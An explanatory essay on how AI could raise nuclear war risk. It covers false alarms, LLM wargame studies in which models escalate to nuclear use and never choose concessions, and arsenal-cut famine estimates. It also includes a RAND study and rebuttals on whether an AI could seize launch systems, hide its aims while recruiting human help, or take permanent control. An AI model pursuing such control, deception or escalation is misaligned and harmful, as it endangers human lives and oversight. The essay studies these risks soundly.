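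The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. They changed them nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think military education may help people judge how far to trust a machine.

This is mildly reassuring, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, so they had less reason to change their minds. They were also students identifying aircraft rather than generals advising a president. And trusting a well-tested system makes sense only if the tests resemble its real use, but no one can test a nuclear warning system against a real nuclear attack.

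People can also trust machines too little. In 1988 the combat system of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, correctly identified an approaching aircraft as a civilian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. People can therefore cause a disaster by overruling a correct machine report, and a nuclear crisis would be at least as stressful.

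Even before an alarm sounds, AI-generated audio, images and video could weaken the human check on it. McGuire points out that AI can also detect fakes, and doubts that nuclear decisions raise a special problem. That is a decent answer when officials have a day to examine a video, but a weaker one against a slow campaign of deception. In 1979, NORAD's staff had a reason to doubt the warning on their screens because there was no crisis at the time. Fakes that had already persuaded a government to expect war would remove that reason.

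### What do language models recommend in a crisis?

Defence staff are already starting to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They could use them to summarise intelligence or draft options long before anyone considered giving the models authority over weapons. Researchers have therefore tested which actions the models select in simulated crises.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of experts and AI models in a wargame, an exercise in which players take the roles of officials or commanders. It gave the same fictional crisis near Taiwan to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. Players could choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the actions about as often as the experts did. The figure was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

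This result was mixed, although later papers often cite it as showing that models are more aggressive than people. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let a new AI weapon pick targets, but all three models were also more likely to choose holding fire unless fired upon. Telling the models that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference, so the models were poor substitutes for a group of people who disagree.

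*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models and included nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell.

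At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Some news coverage wrongly implied that the models chose nuclear weapons in 95 percent of their decisions. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because the accident rule made GPT-5.2's action more severe than the one it had chosen. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing.

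Payne's most interesting result is that GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often when it faced a deadline. In the open-ended games, it rarely used them and lost every time. In scenarios with a deadline, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the games. The deadline scenarios also had different plots, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

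The rules of the game encouraged escalation too. Whichever side chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Using nuclear weapons was therefore a reasonable strategy for winning, and the scoring did not account for the horror that a human leader would presumably feel. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings.

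*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and wording in each. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of responses, depending on the model. They chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent.

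The two studies conflict less than they seem to from these numbers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If two players each had a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, at least one would use them in almost half of 16-turn games. The scoring rules and the deadlines might explain much of the remaining difference.

The models were also inconsistent. When asked the same crisis question five times, they gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. For about a quarter of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others, which an adviser who asked only once would not see. Jensen and colleagues did not put the same questions to people, so their results do not show whether real officials would be more cautious or more consistent. Newer models have also overtaken those tested in both studies.

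Both studies are useful mainly as a warning about the advice AI could give leaders. Neither shows that an AI would start a war, since nobody proposes to let these models make that decision. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that AI will mainly affect how people think about escalation. If the software that drafts options routinely includes a nuclear threat, leaders may come to see such threats as normal.

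### Faster wars and shorter warnings

AI has already sped up conventional war. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which helps find targets, in the 2026 war against Iran, according to Kahn and colleagues. Information that used to take hours or days reportedly reached commanders in minutes. Before that war, 20 people in an American unit had used Maven to do work that took more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq.

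The Iran war did not lead to a nuclear crisis, but it is a weak test because Iran had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed country that lost its airfields and radars within a day might have to decide whether to use its nuclear weapons before diplomats had met. A specialist at RAND warned in an article carried by the World Economic Forum (2018) that AI might make people "think they're going to lose if they hesitate", even though humans would still be in control. A war that moves faster than people can follow would also be difficult to stop, and one of the experts interviewed by Rodriguez sees no good answer yet to that problem.

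Conventional attacks could also damage nuclear systems by accident, a problem specialists call entanglement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an American plan to link all the armed forces, as well as nuclear command and control, through a network that uses AI to interpret incoming data. An opponent might attack such a network only to win a conventional battle, but Washington could reasonably fear that the attack was the first step of a nuclear strike.

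Some new weapons might shorten warning time. According to AI Frontiers, leaders have traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and it argues that hypersonic glide weapons cut this to under ten minutes. These weapons can manoeuvre around sensors and defences, with AI helping to guide them, so defenders detect them later even though they are not much faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles.

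How much time leaders would lose depends on which sensors they have. A glide weapon is launched by a rocket, whose flame infrared satellites can detect. But the glider flies lower than an ordinary warhead, so ground radar detects it later, and its target is harder to predict. Russian and American leaders wait for both satellites and radar to detect an attack, so they might get the first alarm as early as they would for an ordinary missile but confirmation only a few minutes before impact.

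Very short warnings already existed in the 1960s, when one American radar system gave only three to seven minutes' notice of missiles from submarines near the coast, according to the National Security Archive. Hypersonic weapons could make such warnings more common and bring them to places that submarines do not threaten. AI Frontiers adds that leaders under stress tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and had time to discard them.

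### Will leaders keep the decision for themselves?

The AI Frontiers commentary, by the defence analyst Peter W. Singer, is sceptical of all research on models that start nuclear wars. Singer notes that leaders are confident in their own judgment, that voters would object to handing the decision to AI, and that China's system reserves launch authority for one man. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the launch decision. McGuire recalls that when he suggested such a pledge in 2021, Pentagon staff asked why anyone would do otherwise.

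There is some reason to doubt that people will keep control. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that have promised human control in some form, all but Israel and North Korea. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether such promises settle the matter for every nuclear power. The Soviet Union also partly automated the launch process in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter. If the system lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. People stayed involved, but much of the decision was already automated. McGuire himself expects that AI may make many later decisions once nuclear weapons have been launched.

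Singer is probably right about the first launch, but his argument gives little reassurance about the dangers in this section, because they all arise with a person still in charge. He has three similar worries himself: misperception, the speed of new weapons, and an arms race in AI.

The AI race could be unusually frightening because leaders may believe that whoever falls behind will never catch up. Singer notes that China has deterred the United States with about 16 percent as many warheads, yet no leader would feel safe with 16 percent of a rival's AI capability. Intelligence agencies can also count missiles much more easily than they can measure AI capability. Even so, during the Cold War, Americans believed in a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" that did not exist. A government that can't tell whether a rival's AI threatens its nuclear forces might build more weapons to be safe.

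### What would fewer weapons change?

False alarms could still happen with fewer warheads, but they could be easier or harder to recognize because a plausible attack would look different. If the other side had only 300 missiles, a report of 2,000 incoming would be obviously false, but a report of five would be easier to believe than it was in 1983.

The effect of cuts on the pressure to launch depends more on which weapons a government cuts and how it plans to use the rest than on how many it cuts. Scrapping missiles in silos, which an enemy can find, would remove much of the reason to decide within minutes whether to launch. Removing the same number of warheads from submarines would leave the pressure to launch on warning in place, and could increase it by making the silos a larger share of the force. Giving up launch on warning would reduce the danger from false alarms more directly than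 either cut.

Cuts might do more to calm an arms race. Each side could check whether the other was keeping to an agreed limit, even while it could not measure the other's AI. AI could also make some cuts easier. Vaddi suggests that American planners might use autonomous conventional weapons against targets such as mobile missile launchers, each of which might otherwise require two or three nuclear weapons. But the country that owned the launchers would see a new threat to its ability to retaliate, and might put its remaining missiles on higher alert.

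Payne's simulations are weak evidence that arsenal size matters less than time pressure. GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear force in the open-ended games it lost, but its opponents did not predict that it would use the weapons. Adding a deadline changed its behaviour, though having a larger arsenal had not. Real leaders may behave quite differently, but cutting arsenals alone would not give them more time to think.

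## How much harm would smaller arsenals prevent?

The death toll of a nuclear war would depend on how many warheads exploded, how powerful they were and what they hit. The cause of the war would make little difference, so research on the effects of nuclear war also applies to a war that AI helps to start.

### Blast, fire and fallout

A nuclear explosion kills people nearby with heat, a shock wave and radiation. A weapon's yield is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, and The Latecomer puts most of today's weapons at 5 to 50 times the power of the 1945 bombs. The area that the blast destroys grows roughly as the yield to the power of two-thirds, so a 100-kiloton weapon releases nearly seven times the energy of a 15-kiloton one but destroys about three and a half times as much area.

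A warhead that explodes high above a city can start fires over a wide area. One that explodes at or near the ground also throws pulverised debris into its cloud. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a scientific review ordered by the US Congress, reports that highly radioactive fallout then lands nearby within 24 hours, while finer particles travel much further. Military planners would use these low explosions against buried missile silos. An attack on silos in thinly populated country would kill mostly through downwind fallout, whereas an attack on cities would kill mostly through blast and fire.

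How much harm a cut would prevent also depends on where the remaining warheads are aimed. Russia and the United States have enough warheads to aim many of them at each other's silos and bases. A government with only a few hundred might aim at cities instead, to keep its threat of retaliation frightening. The average remaining warhead could then kill more people than it would under today's plans.

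### From soot to famine

In a large war, most deaths might come from hunger in countries that no warhead hit. Burning cities release black carbon, the part of soot that absorbs sunlight. Rain soon washes out any soot that stays low. Soot that gets above the weather, roughly 12 kilometres up, heats the air around it, which rises and carries the soot higher. Winds then spread it around the world, where it can block sunlight for years. The ground below gets colder and drier, and crops fail.

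The best-known famine estimates come from Xia and colleagues, published in Nature Food in 2022. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, cites their main results, which are that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people and one between Russia and the United States more than five billion. Xia and colleagues simulated the climate after wars of six sizes, then used crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country would have. The first five wars in the table are between India and Pakistan. In the largest war, warheads hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan and western Europe. The last column divides the famine deaths by the number of warheads.

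| Warheads on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Starved by end of year 2 | Starved per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 2.6 million |
| 250 | 15 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 3.7 million |
| 250 | 50 | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 5.7 million |
| 250 | 100 | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 8.3 million |
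| 500 | 100 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 5.0 million |
| 4,400 | 100 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 1.2 million |

In the smallest war, farmland cools by up to 1.5°C on average and crops supply 7 percent fewer calories over the first five years, which would be a bigger shortfall than any since United Nations records began in 1961. In the largest war, crop calories fall by about 90 percent and farmland cools by almost 15°C. For comparison, the planet was about 5°C colder than now during the last ice age.

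The famine figures depend on what people do as well as on the climate. Xia and colleagues assume that international food trade stops, that stored food runs out in the first year, and that people eat half the grain now fed to livestock. They also assume that each country feeds as many people as it can at a minimum level and leaves the rest with nothing. But if governments shared food worldwide, gave people all the livestock's grain and wasted none, there would be enough for everyone even after the 500-warhead war. Nobody should count on that, since more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when the world had plenty of food. Still, for all but the largest war, keeping trade going might save as many lives as removing hundreds of warheads.

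The estimates leave out some ways to adapt, such as hardier crops and foods that grow without sunlight. They also leave out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make matters worse. India and Pakistan could not fight the 500-warhead war today, because by SIPRI's count they have about 360 warheads between them.

### How much soot would rise high enough?

Scientists disagree most about whether the soot would rise above the weather. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. Their group at Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, simulated the fireball, the spreading fire and the smoke instead of assuming how high the soot would go. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but the vast majority stayed below 12 kilometres,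 and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

The same group also simulated 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly high in the atmosphere, and found cooling similar to earlier researchers' results. So the two sides largely agree about how soot at that height affects the climate. As *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) explains, they differ over the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow an attack on a crowded city. In a firestorm, many fires merge and a strong column of hot air carries the smoke much higher than an ordinary spreading fire would.

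Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos model had too little fuel, had too much wind, ran for too short a time, and left out the heat that clouds release as they form. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.*, the Los Alamos group ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel and defended the wind and running time, but agreed that the cloud heating needed more research. They also conceded that no firestorm had formed in their model, but argued that one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities anyway because most of the buildings are concrete.

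Simulations by a third group, at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, help to explain the disagreement. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues (2020) varied how much material burned. With 10 kilograms per square metre, the soot quickly washed out of the air and had no effect on the global climate. With 160 kilograms per square metre, and 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, the soot reached the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, and cooled the Earth for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations.

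Ross (2025) says in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that university and civilian government scientists have mostly predicted severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross suspects that institutional interests play a part, since nuclear winter would make it harder to justify planning for a first strike. That may be so, but results from Livermore, a weapons laboratory, support either side depending on the fuel. Surveys of how much burnable material cities contain would do more to settle the dispute than knowing who employs the scientists.

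A National Academies committee reviewed existing research but did not settle the question either. It ran no models and did not cover radioactive fallout. It found that fires and their emissions are the most uncertain of the physical steps, and it recommended that several groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

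The Los Alamos result is a good reason to doubt the top row of the table, but it is weaker evidence about the bottom row, because a war between Russia and the United States would involve many more and much larger explosions, over cities with different buildings. Still, 150 million tonnes is more a conventional figure than a measurement. *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1990 estimate of 20 to 290 million tonnes for a full-scale war between NATO and the Soviet bloc. Even the low end would probably be enough to cause a very serious famine if trade stopped.

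### What would different cuts save?

Famine deaths fall more slowly than the number of warheads used. The two largest wars in Xia's table use weapons of the same yield, so they are fairly easy to compare, although they hit different countries. Going from 4,400 warheads to 500 removes 89 percent of the explosions but only 53 percent of the famine deaths. Going from 500 to 250 halves the explosions but cuts famine deaths by only 17 percent.

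Dividing the lives saved by the warheads removed shows where cuts help most:

- From 4,400 to 500 warheads: (5.34 − 2.51) billion ÷ 3,900 ≈ 0.7 million lives per warhead
- From 500 to 250: (2.51 − 2.08) billion ÷ 250 ≈ 1.7 million
- From 250 to none: 2.08 billion ÷ 250 ≈ 8.3 million

One reason is that attackers would probably hit the biggest cities early, so later warheads would land on places with fewer people and less to burn. The National Academies add that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough. Damage to the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light, seems to level off too. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) reviews simulations in which 5 million tonnes of soot destroys about 40 percent of the world's ozone, and 30 times as much destroys about 75 percent.

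When arsenals are small, harm can grow faster than the number of warheads. In Xia's simulated wars with 15-kiloton weapons, using 250 warheads instead of 100, or 2.5 times as many, causes 3.6 times as many famine deaths. Cheung and colleagues found something similar in a Canadian climate model that nobody had used for this purpose before. When they doubled the soot from 12 to 24 million tonnes, about 2.6 times as much reached the high layer where it lasts for years, because a thicker cloud heats up more and rises more readily. The average cooling six to fifteen years after the war more than tripled.

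In their model, the Earth's surface briefly became warmer in the first summer after the 12-million-tonne war. Other models had not shown this, which is a reason not to put much weight on the exact shape of the curve. But in general, harm rises steeply over the first few hundred warheads and much more slowly over the following thousands.

Today's arsenals are far along the flatter part of the curve. To cut the world total from about 12,000 warheads to 9,000, the nuclear-armed states could dismantle the 2,442 that they have already retired and take the other 700 or so from storage. All 4,012 deployed warheads would remain. The National Academies think that states in a nuclear war would use around half of their weapons, and the largest of their four suggested scenarios has 2,000 explosions, which is about half the number of deployed warheads. The cut would not make a war of that size any harder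 to fight.

Cutting stored warheads would save very few lives in a war that started suddenly, whether through a false alarm or an AI. It might matter a little in a long war that drew on them, but halving the 9,000 warheads would still leave 4,500, more than are used in the largest war in the table. The cut would also leave fewer weapons to steal and make it harder to rebuild a large force.

Cutting the world total to 300 warheads could prevent billions of the deaths expected from a war with thousands of warheads. If states used half of the 300, there would be 150 explosions, the same number as in the National Academies' scenario for a small war between regional powers. On Xia's figures, about half a billion people might starve if the weapons were small, and perhaps over a billion if each had a yield of 100 kilotons.

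That calculation assumes all nine states make cuts. If only Russia and the United States went down to 300 warheads each, the other seven would still have 1,725 and the world total would be about 2,300. A Russian-American war could then involve at most 600 explosions. The danger from a war between India and Pakistan would not change.

The expectation that states would use half their weapons is also based on how human planners think. An AI that had gained control of launch systems might fire every launch-ready weapon it could.

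If the sceptics are right about soot, cutting the number of warheads from 4,400 to 500 would save about 200 million lives instead of nearly three billion. The curve would keep much of its shape, because direct deaths in the table also fall by a little over half. The dispute also makes it hard to set the nuclear-winter ceiling that "When Bits Split Atoms" proposes. Xia's figures suggest that even 100 small weapons might be too many if food trade stopped, while the Los Alamos figures suggest that 100 would be well within the limit.

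### Could a nuclear war kill everyone?

Even billions of deaths would fall short of extinction. In a May 2025 RAND study, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined whether an AI could wipe out humanity, leaving aside whether it would want to. They tried to disprove their own sceptical hypothesis. For nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change, they worked out how an AI might use each one and whether anyone would survive.

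Nuclear weapons were the least promising of these methods for an AI trying to cause human extinction. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study as finding "no plausible way" for an AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction with them. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even if an AI launched all of the roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone because people are too spread out. Attacks on the places with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

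The RAND team could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases. They thought a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, though it was unclear how an AI would do this. In every case, an AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after the people who maintained it had died.

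Other research mostly supports the finding about nuclear weapons. In the largest war Xia models, more than a billion people still have food at the end of the second year, and Australian wheat does relatively well. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions would best survive a global catastrophe, also predicts that the Southern Hemisphere would fare better, partly because it contains fewer likely targets. A much more pessimistic paper, the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, predicts that launch-ready Russian and American weapons could cause a mass extinction like the one that ended the dinosaurs. But it predicts only that most people would die, which could still leave hundreds of millions alive.

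Vermeer nevertheless recommends having fewer nuclear weapons as a "surefire" way to reduce the risk of extinction. The reason is probably that a nuclear war could help another catastrophe cause extinction, even if the entire stockpile could not cause it alone. According to the RAND study, a disease would not have to kill more than 99 percent of people to cause extinction if someone also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. A small, impoverished population would also be more likely to die out in the next natural disaster.

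Those are good reasons to want fewer weapons, but not every cut would help. If a pandemic had already killed almost everyone, a few hundred warheads might be enough to destroy the surviving towns. Deep cuts would do more to preserve a large, functioning population if a nuclear war happened on its own. Nobody has estimated how much either effect would lower the probability of extinction, so "surefire" is probably too strong.

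The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies threats to humanity's survival, replied that RAND had asked the wrong question, because conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI that gained control with similarly limited violence could cause extinction much later, by whatever method it chose. *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), an article in the journal Science, also lists an irreversible loss of human control over AI among the extreme risks.

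RAND's finding about extinction is not evidence that people would keep control. But the Dutch surrender after the bombing of Rotterdam is a poor guide to how easily they would lose it. German troops were already in the Netherlands and could occupy the country. Britain had no German army on its soil, and it kept fighting even though the Blitz killed more than 40,000 British civilians. The occupation of the Netherlands also ended after five years, whereas the Observatory's argument depends on the AI's control being permanent. An AI that threatened cities with nuclear weapons would need some way to enforce its orders afterwards, and for now it would depend on people for its electricity and chips.

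Cutting warheads would be less useful if the Observatory is right about which outcome matters. Frightening a government into surrender takes far fewer weapons than causing a global famine, so keeping AI away from the weapons would matter more than reducing their number. Permanent control by an AI would also be a form of domination, the term *D* in the sum, which a smaller death toll in a war would do little to reduce.

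### Would a less deadly war be more likely?

A cut that would save billions of lives in a war could still do harm if it made war more likely. Gentzel and Southey, writing in The Latecomer, describe this as risk compensation, because people often take more risks when something becomes safer. For example, helmets may have increased deaths in American football at first, because coaches began training players to hit with their heads.

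If every nuclear weapon became a hundred times weaker, each would still be much more powerful than a conventional bomb, but leaders might find it more tempting to use one in a crisis. Smaller arsenals could also increase that temptation, if leaders came to think their country could survive a nuclear war.

A cut that reduces the deaths in a war from *H*₀ to *H*₁ lowers the expected death toll as long as the probability of war rises by less than a factor of *H*₀/*H*₁. Using Xia's famine figures, a cut that shrinks the war from 4,400 warheads to 500 breaks even when the probability rises by a factor of about 2.1 (5.3 ÷ 2.5). If the cut leaves a war of only 100 small weapons, the probability could rise about twentyfold before the benefit disappeared. A cut from 12,000 warheads to 9,000 leaves almost no room for the probability to rise, because it barely reduces the harm, though it would hardly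 embolden anyone either.

It would be very hard to tell from experience whether the probability of nuclear war had doubled. Gentzel and Southey point out that annual risks of 2 percent and 0.1 percent feel the same, although people should expect a nuclear war in their lifetime only at the higher risk. Arsenals have shrunk enormously since the mid-1980s without a nuclear war. This is mildly encouraging, but the Cold War ended during the same period, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the cuts.

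One way risk compensation could work is by reducing leaders' fear of nuclear winter. In the 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that a country that destroyed its enemy without retaliation might still starve in the cold that followed. Ross reports that later researchers call this "self-assured destruction". If leaders believe it, cutting arsenals below the level that causes nuclear winter would remove one of their reasons not to strike first. But leaders who listen to the weapons laboratories may not believe it now, in which case removing the threat of nuclear winter would make them little more likely to strike.

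The best reply to the argument is that as arsenals grow, a leader's fear levels off sooner than the harm does. A president who faces 300 warheads that are sure to arrive can already expect to lose the capital, the largest cities and probably his or her own life. Several thousand more would mostly add famine deaths in other countries, which are unlikely to decide whether the president goes to war. Removing those extra warheads could therefore save many lives without making war much more attractive. Gentzel and Southey similarly recommend keeping the risk high for decision-makers while lowering it for civilians.

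Risk compensation also requires someone to notice the lower risk and choose to act differently. The number of warheads doesn't affect whether a satellite mistakes sunlight for missiles or an AI accidentally enters a military network. Leaders could still make such accidents more dangerous by provoking more crises or taking less care over safeguards. But risk compensation should be weaker for the AI routes that begin with an error than for a war that a government deliberately starts.

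The reply depends on those 300 warheads being able to reach their targets. If a rival thought it could find and destroy most of them first, a small arsenal might frighten it much less than a large one.

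## Would cuts leave nuclear forces easier to destroy with AI?

A small arsenal can deter an attack only if enough of it would survive one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani describe three ways to defeat a rival's ability to retaliate. An attacker could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also disable the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down any missiles the rival launches. AI might help with each, and an attacker would probably try them together.

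Fetter and Sankaran (2024) argue in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that new technologies could let an attacker track submarines, mobile launchers and bombers continuously, but could also help their owners deceive the attacker and keep communicating during a war.

### Can AI find submarines?

Missile submarines can't hide completely. They are made of steel and about 170 metres long, and they make a little noise, slightly distort the Earth's magnetic field and leave wakes that can alter the sea surface above. Each clue is faint, but AI might combine clues from many sensors into a convincing detection. An article in the UK Defence Journal describes swarms of hundreds of uncrewed vessels that share their readings and predict where a submarine will go next. According to *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), an Australian National University study, by the 2050s navies may have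 no way to counter the new detection methods.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a country with a large lead in AI might build a system to find and follow submarines by the mid-2030s. Radar satellites would look for submarines' wakes in any weather. Laser satellites would look for submarines down to about 200 metres, but only under clear skies. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine.

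*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) makes the most detailed technical case that submarines will stay hidden. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and submarines are getting quieter while the oceans get noisier. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently without having detected each other. A searcher can send out pulses of sound and listen for echoes, but the submarine can hear the pulses from much further away than the searcher can detect it. Magnetic sensors work only at close range. Stefanick finds no evidence that radar satellites can reliably track a submarine moving slowly at great depth.

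Better software cannot fully solve the problem of false alarms. Searching a large area of ocean means deciding thousands or millions of times an hour whether a signal is a submarine or noise. Suppose a system makes a million such decisions an hour and wrongly reports a submarine once in a million. It would raise about 24 false alarms a day, when the ocean might hold ten real submarines. Its operators could make it less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the real submarines.

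The submarines also move. A searcher could find every stationary submarine by sweeping the area in strips, but a moving one can enter water that has already been searched. In the standard model of a random search, the probability of finding a submarine is 1 − e^(−t/T), where *t* is the time spent searching and *T* is the time one full sweep would take. That probability is 63 percent after time *T* and 95 percent after 3*T*, and it never reaches 100 percent. Even at 95 percent for each submarine, the chance of finding all ten would be only about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰). An attacker would also need to know where all ten were at the same moment.

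American missile submarines can use tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Russia and China keep theirs closer to home, in waters they can guard with aircraft, mines and sensors. Stefanick argues that new sensors will be easier to install and maintain in these waters than off a distant enemy's coast, so they should help the defender first. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

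Similarly, Sanchez (2026) concludes in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* that a real threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, acoustics and AI, and found that only AI that processes sound from listening devices improves detection, and only gradually.

Sanchez's finding rests on unclassified research, according to an MIT seminar summary, and navies may know more than they publish. Winter-Levy says the United States tracked Soviet submarines better between the 1960s and 1980s than people commonly acknowledge. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. They were therefore less secure than Soviet leaders may have thought, although the US Navy never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

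The sceptics have the better case for now. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* treats drones as a serious threat, but notes that states often fail to detect a rival's submarines even briefly. A submarine could avoid the lasers Pimpale describes by staying under cloud, and could weaken its wake by slowing down. Submarines in port are more vulnerable, because satellites can see them and one warhead could destroy several. If a country has four submarines and only one is at sea, only that one is hard to find and destroy.

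### Can AI find mobile missiles?

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which are probably easier for AI to find than submarines. Satellites can photograph land, and the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. It can train software on pictures of the trucks, and China has paraded some of its trucks through Beijing. The trucks have traditionally moved at night or under cloud, but radar satellites work in the dark and through cloud.

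An attacker who knows where a truck is may still fail to destroy it, because the truck can drive away while the warhead is in flight. If it travels at speed *v* for time *t*, it could be anywhere within a distance *vt*. If each warhead destroys trucks within a distance *r*, covering the whole area takes at least (*vt*/*r*)² warheads. At 60 kilometres an hour and with a destructive radius of 5 kilometres, that means at least four warheads after 10 minutes and 36 after half an hour. AI that supplied more recent positions would greatly reduce the number, while doubling the truck's speed would quadruple it. Real trucks have to follow roads, which limits where they can go.

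A more detailed model gives similar numbers. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that an attacker would need three of the larger American submarine warheads, or five of the smaller ones, to cover the area one truck could reach during a ten-minute flight. One or two nuclear cruise missiles might be enough if launched from very close by, and even conventional weapons might work if the flight took only a few minutes. Geist and Lohn therefore suggest that states agree not to base such weapons near each other's mobile missiles.

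The defender's countermeasures can be very cheap. Lalwani mentions tunnels, decoy vehicles and nets over roads. If a state had 100 real trucks and 300 decoys that looked identical from space, an attacker using three warheads on each vehicle would need 1,200 warheads instead of 300. In a war, the defender could also attack the satellites.

AI might be unusually easy to deceive. At workshops held in 2017 for Geist and Lohn's study, an expert on AI-generated fakes argued that states could hide their launchers by exploiting weaknesses in image-recognition software. Geist has since suggested that AI could act as a "fog of war machine", according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. But software could also get better at spotting decoys. The defender might not find out that its decoys had stopped working, though the attacker could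 not be sure that they had.

### Missile defence and communications

Missile defence matters more when few missiles survive the first strike. Suppose an attacker destroys 90 percent of a rival's missiles and can then shoot down 20 of the survivors. If the rival started with 1,000 missiles, 100 would survive and 80 would get through. If it started with 200, only 20 would survive and none would get through. A deep cut could therefore make even a limited defence useful.

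Even a fairly poor defence is very difficult to build. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's. Warheads travel through space alongside decoys, which usually cost less than the interceptors fired at them. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in orbit to reliably destroy one North Korean missile soon after launch. It would have to spread them around the planet because it wouldn't know where the launch would be. A state could also smuggle a weapon in or use a nuclear torpedo like the one Russia is developing.

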